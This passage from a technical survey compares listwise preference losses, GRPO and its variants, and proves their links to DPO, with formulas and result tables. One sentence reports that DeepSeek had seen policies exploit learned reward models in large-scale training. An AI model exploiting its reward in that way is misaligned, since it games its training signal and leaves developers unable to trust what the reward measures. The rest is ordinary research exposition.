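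Here ψ is an answer's quality label, between 0 and 1, and τ is its current position when the list is sorted by the model's implicit rewards. The first factor grows with the difference in quality. With logarithms to base 2, the second factor is 0.37 for positions 1 and 2 and 0.13 for positions 2 and 3, so the same difference in quality counts nearly three times as much between the top two positions. The weight equals the change in discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search results, from swapping the two answers. The weight depends on how the other answers rank, so Liu and colleagues call the loss listwise although it is a sum over pairs.

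In their example, one list has labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another has 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett–Luce loss can't distinguish them. If the model already has the answers in the right order, the LiPO-λ weights are roughly 40 to 60 times smaller for the second list.

When K = 2, most of these losses turn into familiar ones. There is one pair, and

log(1 + e^−(s_w − s_l)) = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

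which is the DPO loss. If a hinge replaces the logistic function, the sum over pairs of max(0, 1 − (sᵢ − sⱼ)) becomes

max(0, 1 − (s_w − s_l))

A normalised version of SLiC, an older pairwise method, uses a loss that stops widening the margin once it reaches 1. With labels of 1 and 0, ListNet becomes DPO if the targets are the labels divided by their total. If the targets are instead a softmax of the labels, they are 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is lowest at a finite margin. LiPO-λ becomes DPO with a weight that grows with the gap between the two labels.

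### The LiPO experiments of 2024

Liu and colleagues compared these losses on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. The policy was T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from the fine-tuned model and compared every pair using an 11-billion-parameter reward model. An answer's label was its average probability of winning. The pairwise losses used all the pairs from the eight answers, so they had the same data as the listwise losses.

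The table gives the percentage of wins against the target answers from the fine-tuning data. The 95 per cent intervals are about plus or minus one percentage point.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 as judge | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Sigmoid loss on each label | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
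| ListNet | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The PaLM 2 columns deserve more weight than the reward-model columns, because the reward model also supplied the labels and chose the checkpoints. On the PaLM 2 measure, LiPO-λ leads clearly in dialogue, but the intervals overlap on summaries. Human raters who chose among three summaries picked LiPO-λ's 40 per cent of the time, DPO's 19 per cent and Plackett–Luce's 16 per cent. When Liu and colleagues repeated the summary test with an 11-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 27, 25 and 19 per cent.

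They also tried human rankings of three answers from the OpenAssistant dataset, where LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons, DPO 25.5 and Plackett–Luce 23.5. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

LiPO-λ's advantage came from how it weights pairs. With constant weights, it is the same as DPO on all pairs, and holding either of the weight's two factors constant made the results worse on both tasks. The Plackett–Luce loss, which uses the whole list jointly, did no better than DPO on all pairs. Longer lists helped LiPO-λ, but they also helped DPO and provided more text to train on. One of the weight's two factors depends on the labels' values, so LiPO-λ's results partly support training on scores.

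ListNet may have done poorly because its targets were nearly equal. In this experiment the targets were the labels divided by their total, and eight plausible answers tend to have similar labels. The shares are also nearly equal at the start of training, so there is little to correct. Liu and colleagues likewise say that the loss suits sparse labels, such as clicks on search results.

### Ties

The Plackett–Luce model can't represent ties. If the data puts two equally good answers in an arbitrary order, the loss still pushes their scores apart. Training on pairs avoids this by skipping tied pairs, and LiPO-λ gives them zero weight.

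A ranking loss can also leave the order of tied answers open. If B and C tie behind A, training can use only the first choice, whose likelihood in the example is 0.67. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, point out that this first factor is the InfoNCE loss, which is common in contrastive learning. If A and B tie ahead of C, training can use the combined likelihood of A, B, C (0.49) and B, A, C (0.22), which is 0.70 after rounding. Both methods avoid imposing an order on tied answers, but neither trains the model to treat them as equally good. Haldar and colleagues point to a generalised Plackett–Luce model that covers ties for that purpose. The problem is greatest with right-or-wrong checks, where a list of eight answers has at most two distinct scores.

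### Odds that ignore the rest of the list

In the Plackett–Luce model, the odds of choosing answer A over answer B don't depend on which other answers are in the pool, so the model describes choices among near-copies poorly. Suppose A and B are equally good, so each has a probability of one half, and the language model then samples a third answer that is A in slightly different words. Plackett–Luce now gives each answer a probability of one third, but a judge who doesn't care which wording of A wins would still pick B half the time. This case is realistic because answers sampled from one language model often resemble each other.

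Tang and Feng reply that training can still use whole lists if it uses a different choice model. Their framework, ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO), works with any choice model in which the answers' rewards determine the probabilities and the likelihood is easy to compute. DPO and the Plackett–Luce loss are special cases. Their main new example is the Mallows-RMJ model, which assumes a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. The chance of picking answer i is proportional to φ^dᵢ, where dᵢ is the number of answers in the list that the central ranking puts above i, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ = 0.5 and the central ranking is A, B, C, the odds of picking A over C are 2 to 1 when they are the only answers in the list and 4 to 1 when B is added.

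The odds now depend on the other answers, but near-copies are still a problem. If B ranks just below A, its probability at φ = 0.5 is 0.33, and adding a copy of A above B lowers that to 0.14, a steeper fall than under Plackett–Luce.

The model's real attraction may be its tolerance of wrong labels. It uses only order, so its loss for a single winner counts how many other answers the policy scores above the winner. Tang and Feng smooth the count with a sigmoid:

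Mallows-RMJ loss = −log φ(x) × Σᵢ σ(sᵢ − s_w), over the answers other than the winner

The method estimates φ(x) from how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities on the prompt. The gradient is largest when the two scores are close and shrinks as they move apart, whichever is higher. At a margin of −4, DPO's weight is 0.98 and this method's is 0.018, before the factor for φ is applied. A pair therefore has little influence when the policy's scores strongly contradict its label. This is useful if the label is wrong, but if the policy is wrong, it weakens the correction.

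Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with five sampled answers per prompt ranked by a reward model. In the table, "top 1" means the loss used only the winner against the other four answers, and "top 2" means it also used the runner-up. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | ArenaHard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | ArenaHard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
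|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top 2 | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | – |
| Plackett–Luce, top 1 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Plackett–Luce, top 2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

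Tang and Feng conclude that ranked data with the right choice model improves alignment. The raw win rates support this, since Mallows-RMJ trained on the top 2 beats DPO by almost 13 points. The lead falls to 0.7 points after correcting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw lead. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the lead disappears and Mallows-RMJ trained on ordinary pairs scores highest. Changing the loss while keeping one pair per prompt also produces two-thirds of the raw gain. As in LiPO, how the loss weights its comparisons seems to matter more than whether it uses a list.

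The poor result for DPO on all pairs conflicts with LiPO, where training on all pairs did better than training on one. Ranking the top 2 of five answers gives seven pairs. Tang and Feng trained on each pair as a separate example, which took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for one pair and 3.5 hours for the ranked losses. Liu and colleagues instead summed all the pairs for a prompt in a single loss. DPO may have done poorly in Tang and Feng's experiment because the model was updated many more times on the same few answers.

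### Noise in the ranking

A rater can usually find the best of five answers, but may be close to guessing when ordering the third and fourth. Tang and Feng tested this by varying how many ranks the Mallows-RMJ loss used. With one, two, three and four ranks, the length-corrected win rates were 39.2, 42.0, 41.1 and 39.9 per cent. Four ranks determine the full order of five answers, so using the complete ranking did worse than using only the first two ranks. On ArenaHard, though, the results for two, three and four ranks were within half a point of each other. Using only the top ranks is a simple precaution, but it gives up part of the information that made rankings attractive.

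Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the full ranking and prepare for errors in it. Their loss imagines an opponent who may replace the observed ranking with the worst possible one a fraction ρ of the time:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss(observed ranking) + ρ × loss(worst ranking)

Sorting the K answers from lowest score to highest gives the worst ranking, so there is no need to check all K! orders. The numerators in the Plackett–Luce formula have the same product in any order, so only the pool totals change. Those totals stay largest when high-scoring answers remain in the pool longest. In the running example, the worst ranking is C, B, A, with a loss of 3.72 compared with 0.72 for A, B, C. At ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87. The extra term grows as the policy spreads its scores, so it discourages overconfidence.

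To test the method, Wu and colleagues corrupted four-answer rankings from UltraFeedback. One kind of error swapped the two adjacent answers with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked answer to first place. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) with the correct order on held-out prompts. In the corrupted rows, every training ranking has an error.

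| Training rankings | DPO, 0.6B | Plackett–Luce, 0.6B | Robust, 0.6B | DPO, 8B | Plackett–Luce, 8B | Robust, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Lower answer moved to first | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

With the plain Plackett–Luce loss, swapping neighbours lowered the correlation by only about 0.04, while a false winner removed most of it. This fits how the loss weights each choice. At the start of training, the first choice among four contributes log 4 = 1.39 and the last contributes log 2 = 0.69. Noise between close neighbours is therefore a weaker objection to training on whole rankings than it first appears, and errors at the top are a stronger one. False winners harmed DPO even more. The robust version, used here with ρ = 0.05,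 needs careful tuning, because at ρ = 0.10 the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than with the plain loss in all three rows.

Wu and colleagues also trained on fresh answers that a reward model ranked during training. Without the correction, four answers per prompt were no better than two. GPT-4 preferred the larger model's output to the dataset's chosen answer in 23.8 per cent of cases with four answers and 25.0 per cent with two. With the correction at ρ = 0.05, it did so in 28.9 per cent of cases with four answers and 27.7 per cent with two. Most of the improvement came from the correction, which also works on pairs.

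### Ranked f-divergence losses

Haldar and colleagues start from f-divergences, the wider family of measures to which the KL divergence belongs. They build two distributions from the rankings, one of answers in the role of winner and one of answers in the role of loser, and train the implicit reward to tell them apart. With a divergence called total variation, the loss is

f-RPO loss = ½ Σᵢ ρᵢ × (−σ(sᵢ) + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ σ(sⱼ)), where j runs over the ranks below i

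The weight ρᵢ (unrelated to the ρ above) is proportional to K − i, so higher-ranked answers are used as the winner more often. The weight qᵢⱼ is proportional to j − i, so answers far down the list are used as the loser more often. For three answers, the net weights from best to worst are +0.67, +0.11 and −0.78, close to the Plackett–Luce coefficients at the start of training. Haldar and colleagues prove that, with weights like these, the implicit rewards of the best policy never reverse the true quality order.

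They trained base models on lists of five answers and had GPT-4.1-mini compare each trained model with its base model on AlpacaEval. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

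These differences are large for losses that use the same rankings. They are also surprising, because the total-variation loss is pointwise, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pointwise losses performed worse than pairwise ones. Their result may not extend from pairs to lists.

The rankings were unusually clean because the five answers came from five models of varying ability, and Haldar and colleagues kept only lists in which the reward model's scores for neighbouring answers were well apart. That may be why longer lists kept helping in their experiments, while Tang and Feng found little benefit beyond the top two ranks.

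Haldar and colleagues also compared pairs with rankings by training models with DPO and the Plackett–Luce loss for the same number of steps. On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.100 for DPO and 0.113 for Plackett–Luce, and on two other models Plackett–Luce led by 0.005. Even these small leads may come from the extra text, since each Plackett–Luce step processes five answers per prompt, compared with two for DPO. On the same Qwen model, f-RPO reached 0.149 with total variation and 0.165 with reverse KL, a bigger gain than switching from DPO to Plackett–Luce.

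## The case for training on scores compared within a group

A program that checks a mathematical result or runs unit tests can score new answers directly throughout training, so nobody has to infer the reward from preferences. Advocates of group scores conclude that, where such checks exist, training should simply maximise the average reward on fresh answers from the current model. Doing this efficiently requires judging whether each reward is high or low for its prompt, because a correct answer to a hard problem is more informative than one to an easy problem. The rewards for the other answers to the same prompt provide that comparison without extra computation.

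### The policy gradient

The average reward on a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) × R(y) over all possible answers. There are far too many answers to compute its gradient directly, but a short piece of calculus turns the gradient into something a few samples can estimate. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so

∇E[R] = Σ_y R(y) × ∇π(y | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) × R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) = E[R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

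This is the policy gradient. The last expression is an average over the model's own answers, and each answer's coefficient is its reward. The reward can come from any program, because the formula doesn't require its derivative.

Gradient estimates from a few samples can be very noisy. Suppose a model has two equally likely one-token answers, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 9. If the model samples A, the update to A's logit is 10 × 0.5 = +5. If it samples B, the update is 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5. The average is +0.25, which is the correct gradient, but half of the updates have the wrong sign. Subtracting the average reward, 9.5, from both rewards leaves +0.5 and −0.5. The update is then 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 for A and −0.5 × (−0.5) = +0.25 for B, so every sample gives the correct gradient.

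The number subtracted is called a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the standard proof that a baseline b does not change the average update:

E[b × ∇ log π(y | x)] = b × Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b × ∇(Σ_y π(y | x)) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires that b does not depend on the answer it is applied to.

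### Replacing the value model

OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2017, and it became the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons to drop the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It also has to make a prediction at every token, which is hard because the reward usually arrives only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning model, adds that long reasoning makes prediction harder still, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

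GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline instead of a value model's prediction. With right-or-wrong rewards, the mean estimates how often the model solves the problem, which is what a value model would be trained to predict from the prompt alone. The drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, while a value model can in principle identify the point where an answer went wrong.

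The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which seems to break the condition in the proof. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), another group method, avoids the problem by averaging only the other answers. Liu and colleagues show that the two advantages differ only by a constant factor:

rᵢ − mean of the other rewards = G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − mean of all the rewards)

G is the number of answers in the group. For eight answers the factor is 8/7, which has the same effect as a slightly different learning rate.

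*DeepSeek-R1* compares GRPO with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter coding model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its λ setting was at the common default of 0.95, but nearly caught up at 1.0. At 0.95, the final reward's weight in a token's advantage shrinks by 5 per cent for each token that separates the two. Less than 1 per cent is left 100 tokens before the end, so earlier tokens depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions. At 1.0, the final reward keeps its full weight. The comparison supports using GRPO because it needs less compute and is easier to tune, but gives little reason to expect it to produce a better model than well-tuned PPO.

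### From rewards to advantages

A round of GRPO begins with a frozen copy of the current policy, π_old, which generates G answers to each prompt. A checker or reward model scores them, and each answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division puts all groups on a common scale, though researchers disagree about whether it helps.

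Suppose one answer in eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.33. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33 = +2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125/0.33 = −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero. For any share p of correct answers, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. This formula comes from Mroueh, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) takes it as its starting point.

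| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a large positive advantage and a rare failure a large negative one. If all the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set the advantage to 0. Such a group provides no training signal about the task, although its answers take as much compute to generate as any others. This happens on hard prompts as well as easy ones. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will get all eight answers wrong 92 per cent of the time.

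### Clipping and the KL penalty

Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. For its R1 models, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 smaller batches, and made one update from each. The policy had therefore changed 15 times before the last update. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that GRPO corrects for this drift with a ratio, ρ, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, the policy that generated the answers.

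GRPO takes this ratio from PPO, along with a limit on how far it can usefully move. The full objective, which training maximises, is

objective = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [min(ρᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × Dᵢₜ]

The sums run over the answers i and their tokens t, and |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With ε set to 0.2, if an answer has a positive advantage, the reward part of the objective stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20 per cent. If the advantage is negative, it stops lowering the probability after a fall of 20 per cent. The minimum keeps the gradient in place when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, so training can still correct it. With only one update per batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

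The value of ε varies widely, and DeepSeek used 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1. A ratio could then rise to 11 before clipping began. Falls were never clipped, because the lower limit was −9 and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that low values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and degrade performance, while high values can make training unstable.

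The last term keeps the policy near the reference policy. For each token it is

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

This term is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if the policy has doubled a token's probability and 0.31 if the policy has halved it. PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward instead. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that PPO's approach penalises the total drift over an answer and may therefore discourage long answers.

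Some versions of GRPO drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty usually serves to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate. A rule-based checker's accuracy isn't limited to such a region, so they set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. They then don't need to keep a reference policy in memory either.

### Why wrong answers can grow longer

Averaging over tokens with the factor 1/|yᵢ| changes which answers the model learns to give. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.38, but one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000. Each token has a coefficient of −0.0019 in the shorter answer and −0.00019 in the longer one. The penalty per token is ten times weaker for the longer answer, so training discourages it less. Among correct answers, training instead favors the short ones, because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly. *RL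 in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and also finds that fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect answers led to longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct answers alone.

Liu and colleagues propose a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each answer's length, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also found that all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined divide by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text sequence has the same length.

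"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" tested the correction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Answers grew longer as rewards rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO they kept growing after rewards had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was about the same, so the correction's main benefit is that it saves computation. Because Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing the length division.

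Liu and colleagues also suggest that the bias may explain some of the growth in answer length that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, a precursor of R1. Their measurements on 500 MATH problems suggest that it can't be the main cause. Between the base model and R1-Zero, the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters, and the average correct answer from 621 to 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should favour shorter correct answers. The comparison is not exact, because R1-Zero also solves harder problems, which may need longer answers. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, so it is uncertain whether the bias affected R1-Zero.

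### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeekMath*, the first published use of GRPO, in 2024, used a learned reward model rather than a checker. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on mathematics, on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each and β = 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, although the training questions were in English.

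A smaller experiment in the same report, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, gives more direct evidence about the choice of objective. GRPO did better than rejection sampling with fresh answers. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to GRPO's varying coefficients, including negative ones, which rejection sampling lacks. But GRPO also used scores from a reward model, while rejection sampling used only a correctness check, so the difference in rewards may explain part of the improvement.

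DeepSeek applied the method on a much larger scale in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek used rules to score answers, giving points for a correct final result and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far it ended up from the base model.

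R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent with majority voting. This was strong evidence that rewards for final answers alone could greatly improve a capable base model. DeepSeek did not train a comparable model with pairs or rankings, so the result does not show whether group scores work better than either.

Gains like these also depend on how researchers measure the starting point. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 51.4 per cent. But the untrained model scored 38.2 per cent when they removed the template around each question, so nearly half of the apparent gain was available without any training.

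The case for maximising reward is weaker where no reliable checker exists. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It had no alternative for general helpfulness, but it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. In the *Nature* version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up pure reinforcement learning on such tasks is an open challenge.

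### Versions in use in 2026

GRPO is now a family of methods whose parts developers combine freely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents Dr. GRPO, RLOO and a 2025 method called DAPO as fixes for GRPO's known faults. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit and keeps the lower one unchanged. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can reach only 1.2 per cent before clipping stops the increase, so a higher limit lets rare but useful tokens become common sooner. DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so that tokens in long and short answers count equally.

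*RynnBrain* (2026), a report on open models for robots and other physical tasks, stays close to the original algorithm. It uses groups of five answers, divides by the standard deviation and keeps the KL penalty. It computes one probability ratio for each whole answer, as the R1 report does. GSPO, another variant, also uses a whole-answer ratio, which makes training more stable according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), an open recipe for search agents that handle images and text, also describes the standard algorithm, with rewards standardised within each group.

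Three papers from 2026 adopt DAPO's higher clipping limit but differ on normalisation and the KL penalty. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* keeps both the division by answer length and the KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* drops the KL penalty. *PR2* adopts only half of Dr. GRPO's correction, dropping the division by length but still dividing by the standard deviation. All three papers describe specialised models or research experiments, and the largest developers may make different choices for their general-purpose models.

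### Credit for shared steps

Process reward models distinguish good steps from bad ones by scoring each step of an answer, but they need costly training data. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO already does something similar when answers in a group begin with the same tokens, even though it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

GRPO reinforces or discourages a shared step according to the average reward of the answers that contain it. Suppose three answers in a group of six share an opening and then diverge. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the other three answers each have a reward of 0.5. At the shared tokens, the advantages of the first three answers add up because they affect the same probabilities. The total is the same as if each had received the average reward of the three, 0.33. That is below the group's mean of 0.42,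 so training makes the opening less likely. After the answers diverge, the update to each one's remaining tokens depends on its own reward.

The equivalence is exact only under three conditions. First, the answers must match token for token from the start, so two answers share no credit for a step that they word differently or reach after different openings. Second, the loss must average over all the tokens in the group, as it does in DAPO. *DeepSeekMath* doesn't meet this condition because its formula divides by each answer's length. Third, there must be only one update per batch, a condition R1 doesn't meet.

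Shared openings are nevertheless common. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers had no shared opening. With groups of 36, all 1,100 had some overlap. These counts include overlaps of only a few tokens, so they don't show that most reasoning steps get separate credit. The shared portion grew considerably as training progressed and the model's answers became more alike.

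Sullivan and Koller regard part of this behaviour as a flaw. In the example, three answers share an opening, and training lowers its probability three times over even though one of those answers is the best in the group. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of answers that share the text up to that point. This gives common and rare openings equal weight, but it departs from the policy gradient, in which an opening that the model uses three times as often counts three times as much.

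Tests of the variant, λ-GRPO, used models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, each trained with and without a KL penalty. λ-GRPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks in three of the four comparisons. The largest gain was on the Qwen model without the penalty, where λ-GRPO scored 55.8 per cent and GRPO scored 48.4 per cent. Part of that gain comes from a poor baseline run, because the model had scored 51.8 per cent before GRPO training. With the penalty, λ-GRPO scored 57.4 per cent and GRPO scored 53.9 per cent.

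## Whether the three objectives push a model in the same direction

DPO, the Plackett–Luce loss and GRPO are derived differently, but each gives an update of the form Σᵢ cᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x). On a given set of answers, two of them push the model in the same direction if their coefficients cᵢ are proportional. Several papers from 2026 prove close relationships between the coefficients, and one concludes that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. This equivalence nearly holds for the first update when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but it fails when scores are graded or once the policy has moved away from the one that produced the answers.

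### Correct answers minus wrong ones

The proof by Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, starts from GRPO's advantages. If a share p of the G answers in a group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). There are pG correct answers, so their advantages add up to G√(p(1 − p)). The wrong answers' advantages add up to the same number with a minus sign. Let g⁺ be the mean of ∇ log π over the correct answers and g⁻ the mean over the wrong ones. Averaging over the group then gives

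GRPO update = √(p(1 − p)) × (g⁺ − g⁻)

With two correct answers out of eight, the factor in front is 0.43. Each correct answer has a weight of +0.22 and each of the six wrong answers has a weight of −0.07, so before rounding the two groups total +0.43 and −0.43.

DPO's update for a pair is β × σ(−m) × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)), where m is the margin. This is also a positive number times the difference between a preferred answer's gradient and a rejected one's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two methods optimise the same underlying objective and differ mainly in where the answers and preferences come from.

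*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models that use tools over several turns, makes the link to pairs more explicit. g⁺ − g⁻ equals the average of (correct gradient − wrong gradient) over every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. Two correct and six wrong answers make 12 such pairs, so a GRPO step on this group has the same direction as 12 equally weighted DPO steps combined.

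Using the group's mean reward as the baseline balances the pushes on correct and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and a fraction p of the answers are correct. With a baseline b, the correct answers get a total upward push of p(1 − b) and the wrong ones a total downward push of (1 − p)b. These are equal only if b = p, which is the mean reward. For two correct answers out of eight, a baseline of 0.5 would give 0.125 upwards and 0.375 downwards, so the update would mostly suppress wrong answers.

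The equivalence comes from having only two possible rewards more than from anything special about GRPO or DPO. If an objective's coefficients sum to zero and it treats equally good answers alike, two possible rewards mean that all the correct answers share one coefficient and all the wrong ones share another. The zero sum fixes the ratio between the two coefficients, so the update is a multiple of g⁺ − g⁻. The Plackett–Luce loss also meets these conditions on average if training puts tied answers in random order, which makes it equivalent to DPO in the same sense. For two correct and two wrong answers, the coefficients in its first update average +0.58 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

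When answers are sampled from the current policy, raising the probability of correct ones and lowering the probability of wrong ones push the model in the same direction on average, because ∇ log π averages to zero over all the model's answers, as in the proof about baselines. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the average of ∇ log π over its wrong answers must be −1/3 times the average over its correct ones. Fine-tuning on the correct answers alone would therefore move the model in the same average direction on that problem as also lowering the probability of the wrong ones. Comparing correct and wrong answers can still change the noise around that average.

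Wu and colleagues argue that this noise reduction is the real reason GRPO works. Correct and wrong answers to one prompt come from the same model and are similar, so subtracting the wrong answers' gradient, g⁻, from the correct answers' gradient, g⁺, can cancel random variation that they share. If the gradients have a correlation of ρ, subtracting the best multiple of g⁻ leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance of g⁺. GRPO always subtracts g⁻ itself, which may not be the best multiple. If the two gradients have equal variance, g⁺ − g⁻ has a lower variance than g⁺ only when ρ is above 0.5. The paper gives reasons to expect a positive correlation but doesn't show that it exceeds 0.5.

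### Weights across prompts

A training batch mixes many prompts, so the direction of the overall update also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. The methods weight prompts differently even when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The table shows the factor that multiplies g⁺ − g⁻ in the first update on a group of eight answers, divided by its value when half the answers are correct.

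| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | GRPO without the division by the standard deviation | DPO, one pair per prompt | DPO, sum over all correct–wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
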